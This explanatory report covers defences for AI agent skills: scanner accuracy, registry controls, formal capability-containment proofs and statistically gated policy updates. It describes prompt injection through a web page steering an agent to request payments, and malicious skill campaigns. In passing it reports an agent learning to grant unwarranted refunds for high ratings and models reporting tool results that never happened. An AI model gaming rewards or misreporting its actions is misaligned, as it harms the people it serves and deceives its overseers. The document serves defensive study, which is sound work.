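Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Four of the scanners were in use at public registries, and the other two came from the community. The table gives some of the results in per cent:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own | Fixed rules | 92.6 | 0.0 |
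| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 63.9 | 12.0 |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 31.3 | 7.0 |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8 | 22.2 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 13.9 | 8.5 |
| skillscan-security (community) | Fixed rules | 14.9 | 50.4 |
| skill-vetter (community) | Agent with Qwen3.6 | 7.0 | 6.3 |

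Language models helped scanners find many attacks that fixed rules missed, but the results depended on the model. The same scanner, SkillSpector, missed 31% of malicious skills with one model and 6% with another. With the second model, it also blocked three times as many harmless skills. A scan result is therefore hard to interpret unless the registry states which scanner, version and model produced it.

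Nearly three quarters of the malicious test skills were synthetic, and most scanners did worse on skills from real registries. On the 157 rechecked skills, excluding those that were risky or unclear, AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 scored only 0.16 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms.

Many false alarms concerned normal behaviour. Of the findings that Yang and colleagues examined, 36% were about access to passwords, keys or local files. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that issued it. A refund skill could raise the same alarm because it has to log in to the payment system. The misses were often errors of judgement. In 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses, the scanner had detected the threat but classified it as harmless or outside its task. Clearer instructions can correct some of these errors. When Yang and colleagues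 revised skill-vetter's prompts, its average score improved in eight of nine settings.

Using several scanners doesn't establish whether a skill is safe, because they rarely agree on which skills to flag. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA and so have an interest in the results, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the registry but only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. VirusTotal searches for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for potentially dangerous instructions and permissions. ClawHub's final verdict was itself automated, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

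Xiong and Zhang, who are independent of both companies, compared three ClawHub scanners with human judgements. Two annotators labelled 180 skills, drawn from 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to the scanned version. They marked a skill if it raised a concern that a person should review, a broader standard than malice. The language-model scanner found 61% of the marked skills, VirusTotal 25% and the fixed-rule scanner 22%. An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged still deserved review. These rates apply to the 276 skills, not to the whole registry.

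### What does a clean scan tell the shop?

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 95 are malicious, the share found on ClawHub in April. With skill-vetter's error rates from the table, a scan would give:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 88 | 7 |
| Harmless | 624 | 9,281 |

Even with the most accurate scanner tested, only 12% of the blocked skills are malicious, so most warnings are false. Users who see many false warnings may start to ignore them. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues collected reports, so there may be far more false warnings in practice.

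A clean result is more informative. About one skill in 105 is malicious before the scan, compared with about one in 1,300 of those that pass. Scanning is therefore worthwhile against attacks like those in the test. The estimate doesn't apply if an attacker changes the skill after the scan, and it is probably too favourable for real registries, where the scanners made more mistakes.

### Which fixes would have helped?

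*Pinning* a skill means recording the hash of the reviewed files and refusing to load anything else. If the shop had pinned a skill from skills.sh while it was still harmless, its agent would not have loaded the altered version. Pinning wouldn't have helped against ClawHavoc, whose skills were malicious from the start, or against a change to AIR's web page. Pinning also blocks corrections until somebody reviews them.

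A ban on remote instructions addresses AIR's demonstration by requiring the skill to contain all its instructions and forbidding the agent to take new ones from a web page. The ban is hard to enforce because track_parcel has to read the carrier's website, and a model receives both data and instructions as text. Many legitimate skills also download software during installation. SkillSpector flagged the official installation command of SDKMAN, a tool for programmers, because an attacker could compromise the download source. The shop can reduce the risk by letting track_parcel connect only to the carrier, which limits the skill's permissions rather than judging the skill.

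Rescanning can catch altered files and old files that match newly discovered malware. But a changed skill can do harm for up to a day between daily rescans, and each rescan repeats the scanner's usual mistakes. Rescanning also misses changes to an outside page that the skill refers to, unless the scanner reads that page too.

Signatures could help registries hold publishers responsible. *InterSAGE* (2026), which proposes a protocol for communication between agents, claims that checking the distributor's signature and any endorsement prevents attacks like ClawHavoc. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a skill should count as untrusted until somebody has verified it, no matter who signed it. ClawHavoc supports Metere's view, because the attackers published under their own accounts and could have signed their skills with their own keys. Requiring signatures would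 have stopped them only if ClawHub had also required a verified identity or an endorsement from someone who had reviewed the skill. According to Koc and colleagues, signing on ClawHub was still a proposal as of June 2026.

Verifying publishers' identities would still have hindered the campaign by making it harder for banned attackers to return under new names. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Antiy traced 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. A signed declaration of permissions also helps investigators afterwards. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) points out that an insider who publishes a harmful skill would have to sign a list of the permissions it needs. If somebody steals the signing key, though, the signature identifies the wrong person.

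Registries also need someone with the power to remove skills quickly. By July, all the malicious skills from the two most active publishers in *From Instructions to Exploits* were gone from ClawHub. ClawHub hides a skill after more than three reports, which is faster than waiting for a moderator but could let four hostile users hide a legitimate skill.

Removing a skill from a registry doesn't delete copies already installed. After Zenity's report, Vercel and Microsoft took down the malicious skills, but users still had to delete their copies by hand. The shop should therefore put a named employee in charge of every outside skill, with a record of its publisher, its hash and the agents that use it. If the registry withdraws track_parcel, that employee can find and remove every copy the same day.

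## Can a skill be proved to stay within its permissions?

Suppose track_parcel passes its trials and a scan, and the shop pins its files. The skill still has the agent read the carrier's website, and more trials wouldn't help because an attacker who gains control of that site can wait until testing ends. A proof could also cover future runs. If the shop could prove that track_parcel never makes a payment, whatever the website contains, the attacker's timing wouldn't matter.

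In May 2026, Alfredo Metere's *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* proposed a way to prove that a skill stays within the capabilities in its manifest. The proofs cover only this property. An earlier paper by Metere had made such a proof the highest of four verification levels but did not explain how to obtain one.

### Scripts and the model that uses them

For the purposes of a proof, track_parcel has two parts: its scripts and the model that reads its instructions. The scripts, such as a Python program that fetches a page from the carrier and extracts the delivery date, follow fixed rules, so an analyser can work out what they might do. The model's next action depends on its weights, on chance and on everything in its context, including text from the carrier's website. No analysis of the skill's files can determine what the model will do, and Metere doesn't try to prove anything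 about the model itself.

Proving that a skill stays within its permissions doesn't require predicting what the model will do if the operator controls every way the model can affect the world. Metere allows the model three kinds of output: a request for a tool call, a message to the user, or the end of its turn. The runtime, the program that hosts the agent and carries out its tool calls, can stop a call before it reaches the payment system or the disk. The proof therefore assumes that the model may request anything at any time.

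### Capability containment

Let D be the set of capabilities that the manifest declares. Let τ be the trace of a run, which lists in order every tool call the model requests and every effect the scripts produce. If Π(τ) is the set of capabilities that appear in the trace, then the run satisfies *capability containment* when

Π(τ) ⊆ D

The condition holds when the manifest declares every capability that appears in the run. Suppose the manifest for track_parcel declares two capabilities, contacting a server and reading a file. A run that only contacts a server satisfies the condition, but one that also makes a payment doesn't. The manifest may declare more than the skill uses, so a skill whose manifest declared every possible capability would always satisfy the condition.

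Under Metere's definition, a run breaks containment if the agent requests an undeclared action, even if the runtime blocks it. For example, text on the carrier's website might lead the agent to request a payment. None of the three methods below can rule this out, because none of them limits which requests the model can make. They can at best show that no undeclared effect takes place, which is what the shop cares about. The theorem that combines the methods states that containment holds in Metere's stronger sense, but its proof covers only the calls that the runtime allows.

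### Over-estimating what the scripts can do

No program can work out the exact effects of every possible script, so the first method aims for an over-estimate. It uses *abstract interpretation*, in which an analyser runs the script on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. A number becomes a range, and a server address becomes a pattern such as "anything under example.com". Metere gives rules for four kinds of code:

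- A call to a library function adds the effect that a table lists for that function. For example, Python's `requests.get(u)` adds a connection to any server that fits the summary of `u`.
- For a loop, the analyser repeats its rules until the summary stops growing, and makes the summary coarser if that takes too long.
- If the script can run text as code, as with Python's `eval`, the analyser assumes that the script can do anything.
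- If the script starts another program, the analyser assumes that this program can do anything, unless it has analysed that program too.

Suppose the refund script opens a file whose path is `orders/` followed by the order number the customer types. The analyser can't determine what the customer will type, so its summary has to cover every possible text, including `../cards`, which leads out of the orders folder. It reports that the script might read files elsewhere, even if no customer ever types such text. The programmer can prevent this report by having the script accept only digits, provided the analyser can take that check into account.

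An analysis is *sound* if it never misses an effect that the script can produce. If the manifest permits every effect in a sound over-estimate, it also permits every effect of a real run. If the over-estimate goes beyond the manifest, the skill may still be harmless, because some of those effects may never occur. *SkillSentry* (2026) points out that a skill's files alone don't show whether suspicious code ever runs. It therefore runs the same task with and without the skill, from the same starting state, and looks for effects that the skill causes but its description doesn't cover. Such a test can confirm a violation but can't prove that there is none.

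### Typed tool calls

The second method deals with the calls that the model requests. A *refinement type* is an ordinary data type with a condition attached, such as "a whole number between 0 and 255". Metere gives the function that carries out tool calls the type

{e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ D} → Result

An envelope e is a requested call with its arguments, and cap(e) is the capability the call needs. The function accepts a call only if the manifest declares that capability. A type checker examines the runtime's source code before it runs and rejects the code if any path could forward a call that needs an undeclared capability.

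The type checker can't examine the calls, because the model hasn't written them yet. It can only establish that the runtime tests each call when it arrives. Metere's advice to keep either the type or the check in the running program, but not both, is therefore risky. The simplest version of the method uses TypeScript, whose compiler removes the types, so without the runtime check nothing would stop an undeclared call.

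The first two methods depend on each other. The model might request a permitted call that starts a script, and the script might then contact an undeclared server. That connection isn't a tool call and doesn't pass through the typed function, so only the analysis of the script can rule it out.

### Searching every short session

The third method is *bounded model checking*, which looks for a violation in any session up to a fixed length. Here a violation is a change in the world without a matching approved call in the audit log. The search describes a session only by the order of the capabilities it uses. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for everything outside the manifest, there are 11 possibilities at each step. Over eight steps, this gives

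11^8 = 214,358,881

sequences. Shorter sessions are the beginnings of these, so the search covers them as well. Each further step multiplies the work by 11:

| Steps | Sequences | Time at a million sequences per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14,641 | 0.01 seconds |
| 8 | About 214 million | 3.6 minutes |
| 12 | About 3.1 trillion | 36 days |
| 100 | About 1.4 × 10^104 | Far longer than the age of the universe |

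For longer sessions, Metere proposes an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. It can rule out many sequences at once instead of listing them. The bound on sequence length should be the number of calls after which the runtime compares its log with the state of the world, typically about 100. Beyond that bound, the shop relies on the comparison, which can detect a violation only after it has happened.

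### A skill that carries its proof

The shop didn't write track_parcel and has no reason to trust a publisher who claims to have proved something about it. In proof-carrying code, as *PCM* (2026) describes it, the producer of untrusted code supplies a proof of a safety property, and the consumer runs a small checker instead of trusting the producer. Finding a proof can be hard, but a finished proof lists its steps, so a program can check them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies the idea to individual tool calls, credits it to George Necula's work of 1997.

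Metere adapts this to skills. The publisher adds four files to the skill: the effects that the analyser inferred, the type checker's result, the solver's result, and a signed statement that ties the other three to the manifest. Each time the runtime starts, it

1. verifies the signature on the skill and its manifest;
2. checks that whoever signed the statement has the authority to vouch for a formal proof;
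3. analyses the scripts again and compares the effects with the recorded ones;
4. type-checks the function for tool calls against this manifest;
5. repeats the solver's search.

If every step succeeds, the runtime accepts the skill as proven. Otherwise it treats the manifest as a mere declaration.

A publisher therefore gains nothing by inventing a favourable analysis. But Necula's consumer only checks a finished proof, whereas Metere's runtime redoes much of the work, so the shop has to trust the analyser and the type checker as well as a small proof checker. *Harnessing Agent Skills* describes this as a general trade-off in which an independent verifier reduces reliance on the agent's own reports but becomes another component that the operator must trust. Metere addresses this by recording the exact version of each tool, so that operators can audit it once or replace it with a verified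 one.

### From manifest to admission

Metere demonstrates the procedure on a skill called summarise-fetched-html. The skill's manifest allows it to contact servers under example.com and read from a cache folder. Its only script fetches a web page, saves it in the cache and reads it back to summarise it.

The analyser, Semgrep, finds three effects, because saving the page also counts as a write to disk. The operator can either rewrite the script or declare the third effect, and in the example declares it. The type checker then accepts the manifest, and the SMT solver Z3 verifies in a few seconds that no session of up to 100 calls contains a violation. Once an authorised signer has signed the bundle and the runtime has repeated the checks, the runtime no longer asks a person to approve irreversible calls that the manifest declares.

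According to Metere, the most common practical benefit of the static analysis is catching undeclared effects like this one, because scripts change and their manifests fall out of date. An operator can also make a failed proof succeed by granting the skill more permissions, as in this example. A person still has to decide whether the skill should be allowed to write to the cache.

The proof also depends on the analyser's table of effects. If an entry were wrong, the publisher's proof and the runtime's recheck would both repeat the mistake. The example treats the write to the cache as reversible, while Metere's rule for Python treats opening a file for writing as irreversible. The script may write its file in some other way, which could explain the difference.

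### What the published code does

Metere, the paper's only author, also develops enclawed, the open-source runtime that contains the implementation. By default, the implementation searches scripts for text patterns, raises an error when a call needs an undeclared capability, and lists possible sessions one at a time, without using Semgrep, Z3 or a type checker.

The soundness theorem requires an analyser that never misses an effect, but text patterns miss any effect written in a way they don't cover. The implementation makes worst-case assumptions about constructs such as `eval`, which closes one obvious way around the patterns. Listing sessions also can't reproduce the search in the worked example, because three capabilities and the outside symbol give 4^100, or about 1.6 × 10^60, possible sequences of 100 calls. The code identifies each search only by the declared capabilities and the number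 of steps. Two skills with the same manifest would therefore presumably get the same result whatever their scripts contain, so the search tests the runtime's gate more than the skill.

All 53 of the project's own tests pass, including some with altered evidence files and unauthorised signers. But the proofs are only sketches, and nobody outside the project appears to have published a check of the proofs or the code by October 2026.

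### A second analysis, tested on 540 skills

Bhardwaj, also working alone, built an analyser called SkillFortify around a model of an attacker who can intercept, change, withhold and insert skills anywhere between author and user, publish skills with false manifests, and alter registries. The attacker can't forge signatures or break out of a properly built sandbox. Bhardwaj argues that this attacker can reproduce anything another attacker could do under the same assumptions, so a defence that withstands it would also withstand the others. The model doesn't cover attackers who steal a signing key or find a flaw in the sandbox.

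SkillFortify assigns a skill one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) for each of eight resources, such as files, the network and the command shell. It infers these levels from the skill's text. A web address implies at least read access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. The skill passes if no inferred level exceeds the declared one. The check applies only to skills that declare their permissions, which the SKILL.md format doesn't require.

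Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes SkillFortify's check can't exceed its declared levels, but the proof covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts. If track_parcel read a web address from a file and then connected to it, SkillFortify wouldn't extract the connection, because it doesn't trace how a program's steps follow from one another. Metere's design would treat the unknown address as if it could be any server, and would reject the skill if the manifest allowed connections only to the carrier. Bhardwaj also specifies what a sandbox would have to guarantee while a skill runs, but SkillFortify doesn't include a sandbox.

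For the evaluation, Bhardwaj generated 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. SkillFortify caught 250 of the malicious ones and flagged none of the harmless ones:

| Type of attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Six types, including remote control, cryptocurrency mining and file tampering | 126 of 126 |
| Theft of data or passwords, and disguised code | 99 of 104 |
| Instructions meant to manipulate the model | 21 of 24 |
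| A name almost identical to a popular skill's | 4 of 8 |
| The same name as a company's private skill | 0 of 8 |

SkillFortify examines each skill by itself, so it has no list of other skills' names with which to recognise the last two attacks.

These results are not evidence for the theorem, because matching known attack patterns was enough to catch all 250 skills. A further analysis, which looks for encoded data combined with an outside connection, raised 44 alarms, all about skills the patterns had already caught. Bhardwaj reports this as a negative result and argues that the formal part contributes a guarantee rather than more detections.

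The detection rates are probably too favourable as well. The scanner's patterns and the benchmark's attacks come largely from the same incidents. Bhardwaj also generated the harmless skills to contain nothing malicious, whereas real harmless skills often start programs and contact servers. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) combined 13 public sources into a test set of 9,740 skills, on which off-the-shelf scanners reduced false alarms only by missing many more malicious skills. On skills from real registries, SkillFortify is therefore unlikely to match its benchmark result of catching 93% of attacks with no false alarms.

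SkillFortify's "formally verified" label is also misleading. A skill receives it if its trust score reaches 0.75, and by default the static analysis makes up only 30% of that score. The rest comes from who published the skill, how many people use it and whether it has had security problems. A skill with full marks on these three and only 0.2 out of 1 for the analysis would score

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

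If it depended on no other skills, it would count as formally verified even though the analysis had found problems.

### Within its permissions and still harmful

Even if Metere's methods worked exactly as described, a valid proof for the shop's issue_refund skill would not show that it pays the right customer the right sum. Containment as defined concerns only the kind of effect, not its amount or recipient. The skill has to declare payments because it exists to make them, so the proof would still hold if it paid twice or paid a stranger.

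A proof that a skill stays within the permissions in its manifest is also the same for every task. If a customer asks only when a refund will arrive and the agent makes another payment, containment still holds as long as the manifest permits payments. *SkillScope* (2026) instead applies the principle of least privilege to each task separately. Under this principle, a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job.

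An agent can also do harm through text without using any capability, for example by including another customer's address in its reply. Metere lists this as a gap and leaves it to a separate filter for sensitive data. Two other listed gaps are changes in the world between a call's approval and its execution, and someone pressuring or tricking a person into approving a call.

A permitted call can leak much more data than Metere claims. Metere puts the most that a manipulated model can leak per call at log₂(|D| + 1) bits, where |D| is the number of capabilities in the manifest. For ten capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits. This limit covers only the choice of capability, but a call also has arguments. A single permitted request to a web server can contain a customer's address, which takes hundreds of bits. Limiting the servers a skill may contact restricts who receives the data but not what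 the skill sends.

The proof also depends on every tool call passing through the gate. Adopting SKILL.md doesn't guarantee this, although Metere writes that every harness that adopts it meets the condition. SKILL.md is a file format, and only some host programs honour even its list of pre-approved tools. ClawHavoc's skills could have got around a gate by persuading users to install the fake prerequisite by hand. A running script's effects don't pass through the gate either, so an error in the static analysis could go unnoticed. An operating-system sandbox that blocks undeclared connections would provide a second defence.

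### Proving that the refund is right

Proving more than the kind of effect requires a formal definition of a correct action. *VASO* (2026) does this for the order of events. It turns an agent's plan into a diagram of possible states and steps, and a verifier checks the diagram against rules in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen before or after something else. The shop could use such a rule to require the agent to look for earlier refunds before it pays.

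*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches a way to check individual actions. A developer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each action in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The model proposes an action, and a small program checks the precondition, carries out the action and checks the postcondition. For a refund of $120, the precondition could be that the parcel arrived at most 30 days ago and that at least $120 of the price remains to be refunded. The postcondition could be that the total refunded on this order has risen by exactly $120 and that no other order has changed. These conditions would rule out a refund of the wrong amount and a second refund after the full price had been refunded.

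The program checks these conditions against a model of the shop's records, so the records must also be accurate. An agent's own report isn't enough. *PCM* cites evidence that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred, and it requires a signed record from a service the agent can't control. Such a record could show that the payment took place, but not that the shop owed it.

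The conditions can also be wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* notes that a policy can leave safety gaps or block safe calls even when the system enforces it correctly. If the developer's precondition wrongly counts the 30 days from dispatch, the program will apply that error to every refund.

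## What evidence can a policy stored in weights offer?

If a shop's written rule mistakenly counts 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery, somebody can find the word and change it. Suppose the shop instead trains a neural network to decide whether to pay a refund, send a replacement or pass the case to a manager. Training adjusts thousands of numerical weights, and none of them stands for "30 days from delivery". If the network makes the same mistake, nobody can find it by reading the weights, and the further training that corrects it may also change decisions about broken parcels or foreign orders.

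These side effects can be large. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, simulated a robot that learned ten pushing tasks one after another. When each update trained it only on the newest task, its success rates on the earlier tasks ended an average of 79.9 percentage points below their peaks. Another kind of update changed only the parameters reserved for the new task, so it couldn't affect the earlier tasks. The structure of an update can therefore be evidence in itself. If the shop's software loads an adapter only for refund cases, the adapter can't change how the agent answers questions about delivery times.

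Most training does not rule out dangerous policies in advance. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a developer who wants to train a robot's network without ever considering one that would hurt a person. The developer can't exclude the dangerous networks because nobody can tell from the weights which ones they are. Evidence of safety has to come from the policy's behaviour, from a proof about the whole network, or from a separate component that limits what the policy can do.

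### Judging a new policy from old logs

The shop can learn something about a new policy before it handles any customers. Suppose the current policy answers complaints about damaged goods at random, with a refund 80% of the time and a replacement 20% of the time. In 100 logged cases, 48 of the 80 refunds and 18 of the 20 replacements settled the complaint, a success rate of 66%. The new policy would choose each answer half the time.

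*Importance weighting* counts each logged case more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less often the candidate would have acted that way:

w = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

A refund gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a replacement gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated success rate of the candidate is

(48 × 0.625 + 18 × 2.5) / 100 = 0.75

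This works because the old policy's probabilities cancel. If r(a) is the average result of action a, then

Σ new(a) × r(a) = Σ old(a) × [new(a)/old(a)] × r(a)

The left side is what the shop wants to know, and it can estimate the right side from its logs.

The calculation needs the exact probability with which the old policy chose each action. It also assumes that future complaints will resemble past ones, and that the old policy sometimes took every action the new one might take. If the old policy never took one of those actions, the logs contain no examples of it to reweight, and Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that the method then underestimates the new policy's performance. Such an underestimate is cautious when the shop is estimating benefits, but when it is estimating harm, it makes the new policy look safer than it is. If the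 old policy never paid more than $200 without approval, the estimated harm from such payments is zero, however often the new policy would make them.

### Why long tasks make the estimates unstable

Most tasks involve several decisions, and the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two options with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses the first option 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. A standard rule of thumb divides the number of runs by the average squared weight, which here is 1.04 to the power of the number of steps:

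| Steps in the task | Weight if both options occur equally often | Largest possible weight | What 1,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.2 | 962 runs |
| 10 | 0.82 | 6.2 | 676 runs |
| 50 | 0.36 | 9,100 | 141 runs |
| 100 | 0.13 | 83 million | 20 runs |
| 200 | 0.02 | 7 × 10^15 | Less than one run |

The estimate is still right on average, but on long tasks that average depends on rare runs with very large weights. Most sets of logs contain none of these runs and give an estimate that is too low, while a set that contains one can give an estimate that is far too high.

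Several methods reduce the problem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which introduces some bias but can make the estimates vary much less. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's prediction of the result and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports much larger improvements with this method in a test where a simulated car had to climb a hill, mainly because no policy that differed much from the old one could be accepted with plain weighting. None of these methods can supply information about situations that the logs don't cover.

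### Keeping the old policy unless the evidence is strong

An estimate of 75% isn't enough to replace a policy that achieves 66%, since the estimate could be 75% by luck. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh therefore require a lower confidence bound to reach the standard. The operator chooses the standard, often the old policy's own performance, and an error probability δ, such as 5%. The procedure, *high-confidence policy improvement*, has three steps:

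1. It uses a fifth of the logged runs to search for one candidate that should perform well and pass the later test.
2. It uses the other four fifths to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance.
3. If the bound reaches the standard, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in use.

The split matters because a search through thousands of policies will find some that perform well on the first set of runs by chance. Only one candidate is ever tested on the second set.

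Rare, enormous weights make confidence intervals hard to estimate, as *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains, so the number of runs the procedure needs depends on how the bound handles them. The safest bound, from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), adds no assumption about the shape of the data. On the hill-climbing task, it never approved a change after 50 runs, but it did after 900. Two approximate bounds, a t-test and a resampling method called the bootstrap, needed fewer runs. In a version that kept collecting data, the bootstrap allowed improvements after as few as 50 runs. With the approximate bounds, the error rate can exceed the promised level, but it didn't in these experiments. The procedure wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of cases on the hill-climbing task, and in none on a small grid world or an advertising task based on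 a company's real data.

Later comparisons suggest that the amount of data required is still a serious obstacle. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) ran the 2015 procedure at a confidence level of only 10%, or none at all, presumably because the procedure would otherwise have proposed too few policies to compare.

The guarantee also covers only one round. The original paper stated that the chance of an error over any number of rounds was at most 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds. If δ is 5%, the bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so an operator who updates a policy every week has no guarantee after about five months unless each round uses a smaller δ.

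### Separating harm from reward

In the simulated customer service that Shao and colleagues studied, an agent learned to grant unreasonable refunds because customers rated them highly. A test that required the ratings not to fall would have approved that change. The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues addresses this by letting the user define the undesirable behaviour separately from the goal. An algorithm is *Seldonian* (after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels) if it satisfies

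P[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g measures the undesirable behaviour, where any value above zero is unacceptable. The shop could let g be the increase in wrong payments and still train the network to please customers. The algorithm searches for a candidate policy on one part of the data and tests it on the other. It returns no solution if the test doesn't show with enough confidence that g is zero or below.

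Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on a policy that calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, using a detailed computer simulation of human metabolism in place of patients. A conventional algorithm whose objective penalized low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers call the experiment a proof of principle and don't recommend the policies for patients. The version they used is "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that its guarantee relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average of finitely many results exactly follows a normal distribution.

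As with the 95% bounds for skills, the probability describes the procedure, not how often a given policy behaves well. The diabetes study constrained the average amount of low blood sugar, so a policy could satisfy the constraint and still harm a particular person on a particular day.

### A simulator can approve its own mistakes

Robot developers usually train policies in simulation, where a crash damages no hardware. A policy that does well in simulation may still fail on the real robot, partly because training favours policies that benefit from the simulator's errors.

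Further trials in a wrong simulator repeat its error. Ma and Wu measured this with a deliberately simple example. They fitted a straight-line model to an environment in which harder pushes had less and less additional effect, then had a program try 256 pushes in the model and keep the best. Its success rate was 40.8 percentage points higher in the model than in the true environment. When they drew new simulated trials for each attempt, the gap was still 41.9 points. Both gaps were below half a point when the straight-line model was correct.

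Testing a candidate policy on the real machine can cause damage if the policy is unsafe. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that avoids this risk. The candidate trains only in simulation, while a policy already known to be safe keeps running in the real environment. Dejavu then uses importance weighting to estimate, from the safe policy's real runs, how much harm the candidate would do. It promotes the candidate only if an upper bound on the expected harm is below a fixed limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data or never pass, but it can't weaken the safety guarantee.

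Dejavu checks the bound as new runs arrive and divides one error budget among all future tests. Similar betting and budget rules also work for skills. When a candidate passes, its share of the budget goes to later tests. In the experiments, the target was to keep the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy below 10%, including 2.5 percentage points for the possibility that the first policy was already unsafe.

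### How well did Dejavu work?

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a simulated running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazards on its way to a goal, and a small grid with icy tiles. Each had a training simulator that was deliberately too optimistic. The "real" environment was also a simulation, so no physical robot took part. Over 20 repetitions, Dejavu kept within its promised error rate on all three tasks:

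| Method | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Updates the policy directly in the real environment | Highest reward, but often exceeded the harm limit |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation with a safety penalty and deploys without a test | Safe, but with less reward than Dejavu, and needed tuning for each task |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Tests each candidate on logged runs | Safe, but hardly improved |
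| Dejavu | Tests each candidate on logged runs, with a shared error budget | Safe, with the highest reward of the safe methods |

"Safe" here means the average harm stays below the limit. Each step above 3.21 metres per second adds 1 to the running robot's harm score, with later steps counting less, and the limit is 5. A safe policy may therefore exceed that speed in every run, as long as it doesn't do so too often.

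The guarantee also rests on an assumption that can fail in practice. Dejavu caps weights at about 2.7 to keep rare runs from dominating, and the theorem assumes that no weight ever exceeds the cap. When one does, capping it makes the candidate look less harmful than it is. Tangri and Calliess check for this by measuring the share of the total weight that remains after capping, which should be 1. It averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the hazard task and 0.98 for the grid. If the same share of weight were lost at every step, their formula would allow the true harm from the running robot's policy to exceed the estimate by up to 20, which is four times the limit. That is a worst case, and in separate evaluation runs the deployed policies kept to the promised rate. For the running robot, though, those runs are better evidence of safety than the theorem.

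Tangri and Calliess don't report how many useful candidates Dejavu refused, but they say that many of the candidates that run out of data are safe and are just too close to the limit for the test to prove it. By their formula for the minimum amount of data, a candidate in the running robot's first test with a true average cost of 4, below the limit of 5, would need more than 2,100 runs on average, and the test stops at 1,024. A candidate with a cost of 2 would need at least about 700. Dejavu therefore favours policies that are much safer than required. Even so, it used an average of 9.6 million steps in the running robot's "real" environment.

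### Counting the useful updates that a gate refuses

A gate that refuses every update admits no harmful ones, as Singh's simulation of 496,000 decisions showed. Ma and Wu propose also counting *missed opportunities*, which are cases where at least one proposed policy meets the standard but the gate adopts none that does. If four candidates meet the standard and the gate adopts one of them, that does not count as a missed opportunity.

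In Ma and Wu's pushing simulation, the robot started with two tasks and then had eight chances to learn another. To meet the standard, a proposed policy had to gain at least five points over the current one on the new task and lose no more than five on any earlier task. Ma and Wu ran the simulation 32 times, for 256 rounds in all, and tested three statistical gates on the same proposals. At least one proposal met the standard in 233 rounds.

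| Gate | Admitted with 2,000 test runs per update | Admitted with 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based only on the range of possible results | 0 | 0 |
| Bound that also uses the observed variance | 0 | 195 |
| Paired comparison that counts changed results | 81 | 229 |

None of the gates admitted a policy that broke the standard. The first gate failed because it doesn't account for how rarely the old and new policies disagree. Even if every old task had the same result under both policies, this gate would need 4,229 pairs of runs for each of three comparisons, or 25,374 runs in total. The paired gate needs 117 pairs per comparison to show that nothing got worse, and it can need more to show that performance on the new task improved.

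These figures come from a fixed series of proposals. When each robot instead continued from whatever its own gate had admitted, with 2,000 test runs per update, the results were less favourable to testing:

| Way of updating | Missed opportunities | Final success over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 233 of 233 | 31.4% |
| Train on the newest task, no gate | 154 of 155 | 28.1% |
| Train on new and stored old examples, no gate | 0 of 241 | 100% |
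| Paired gate | 145 of 240 | 59.6% |

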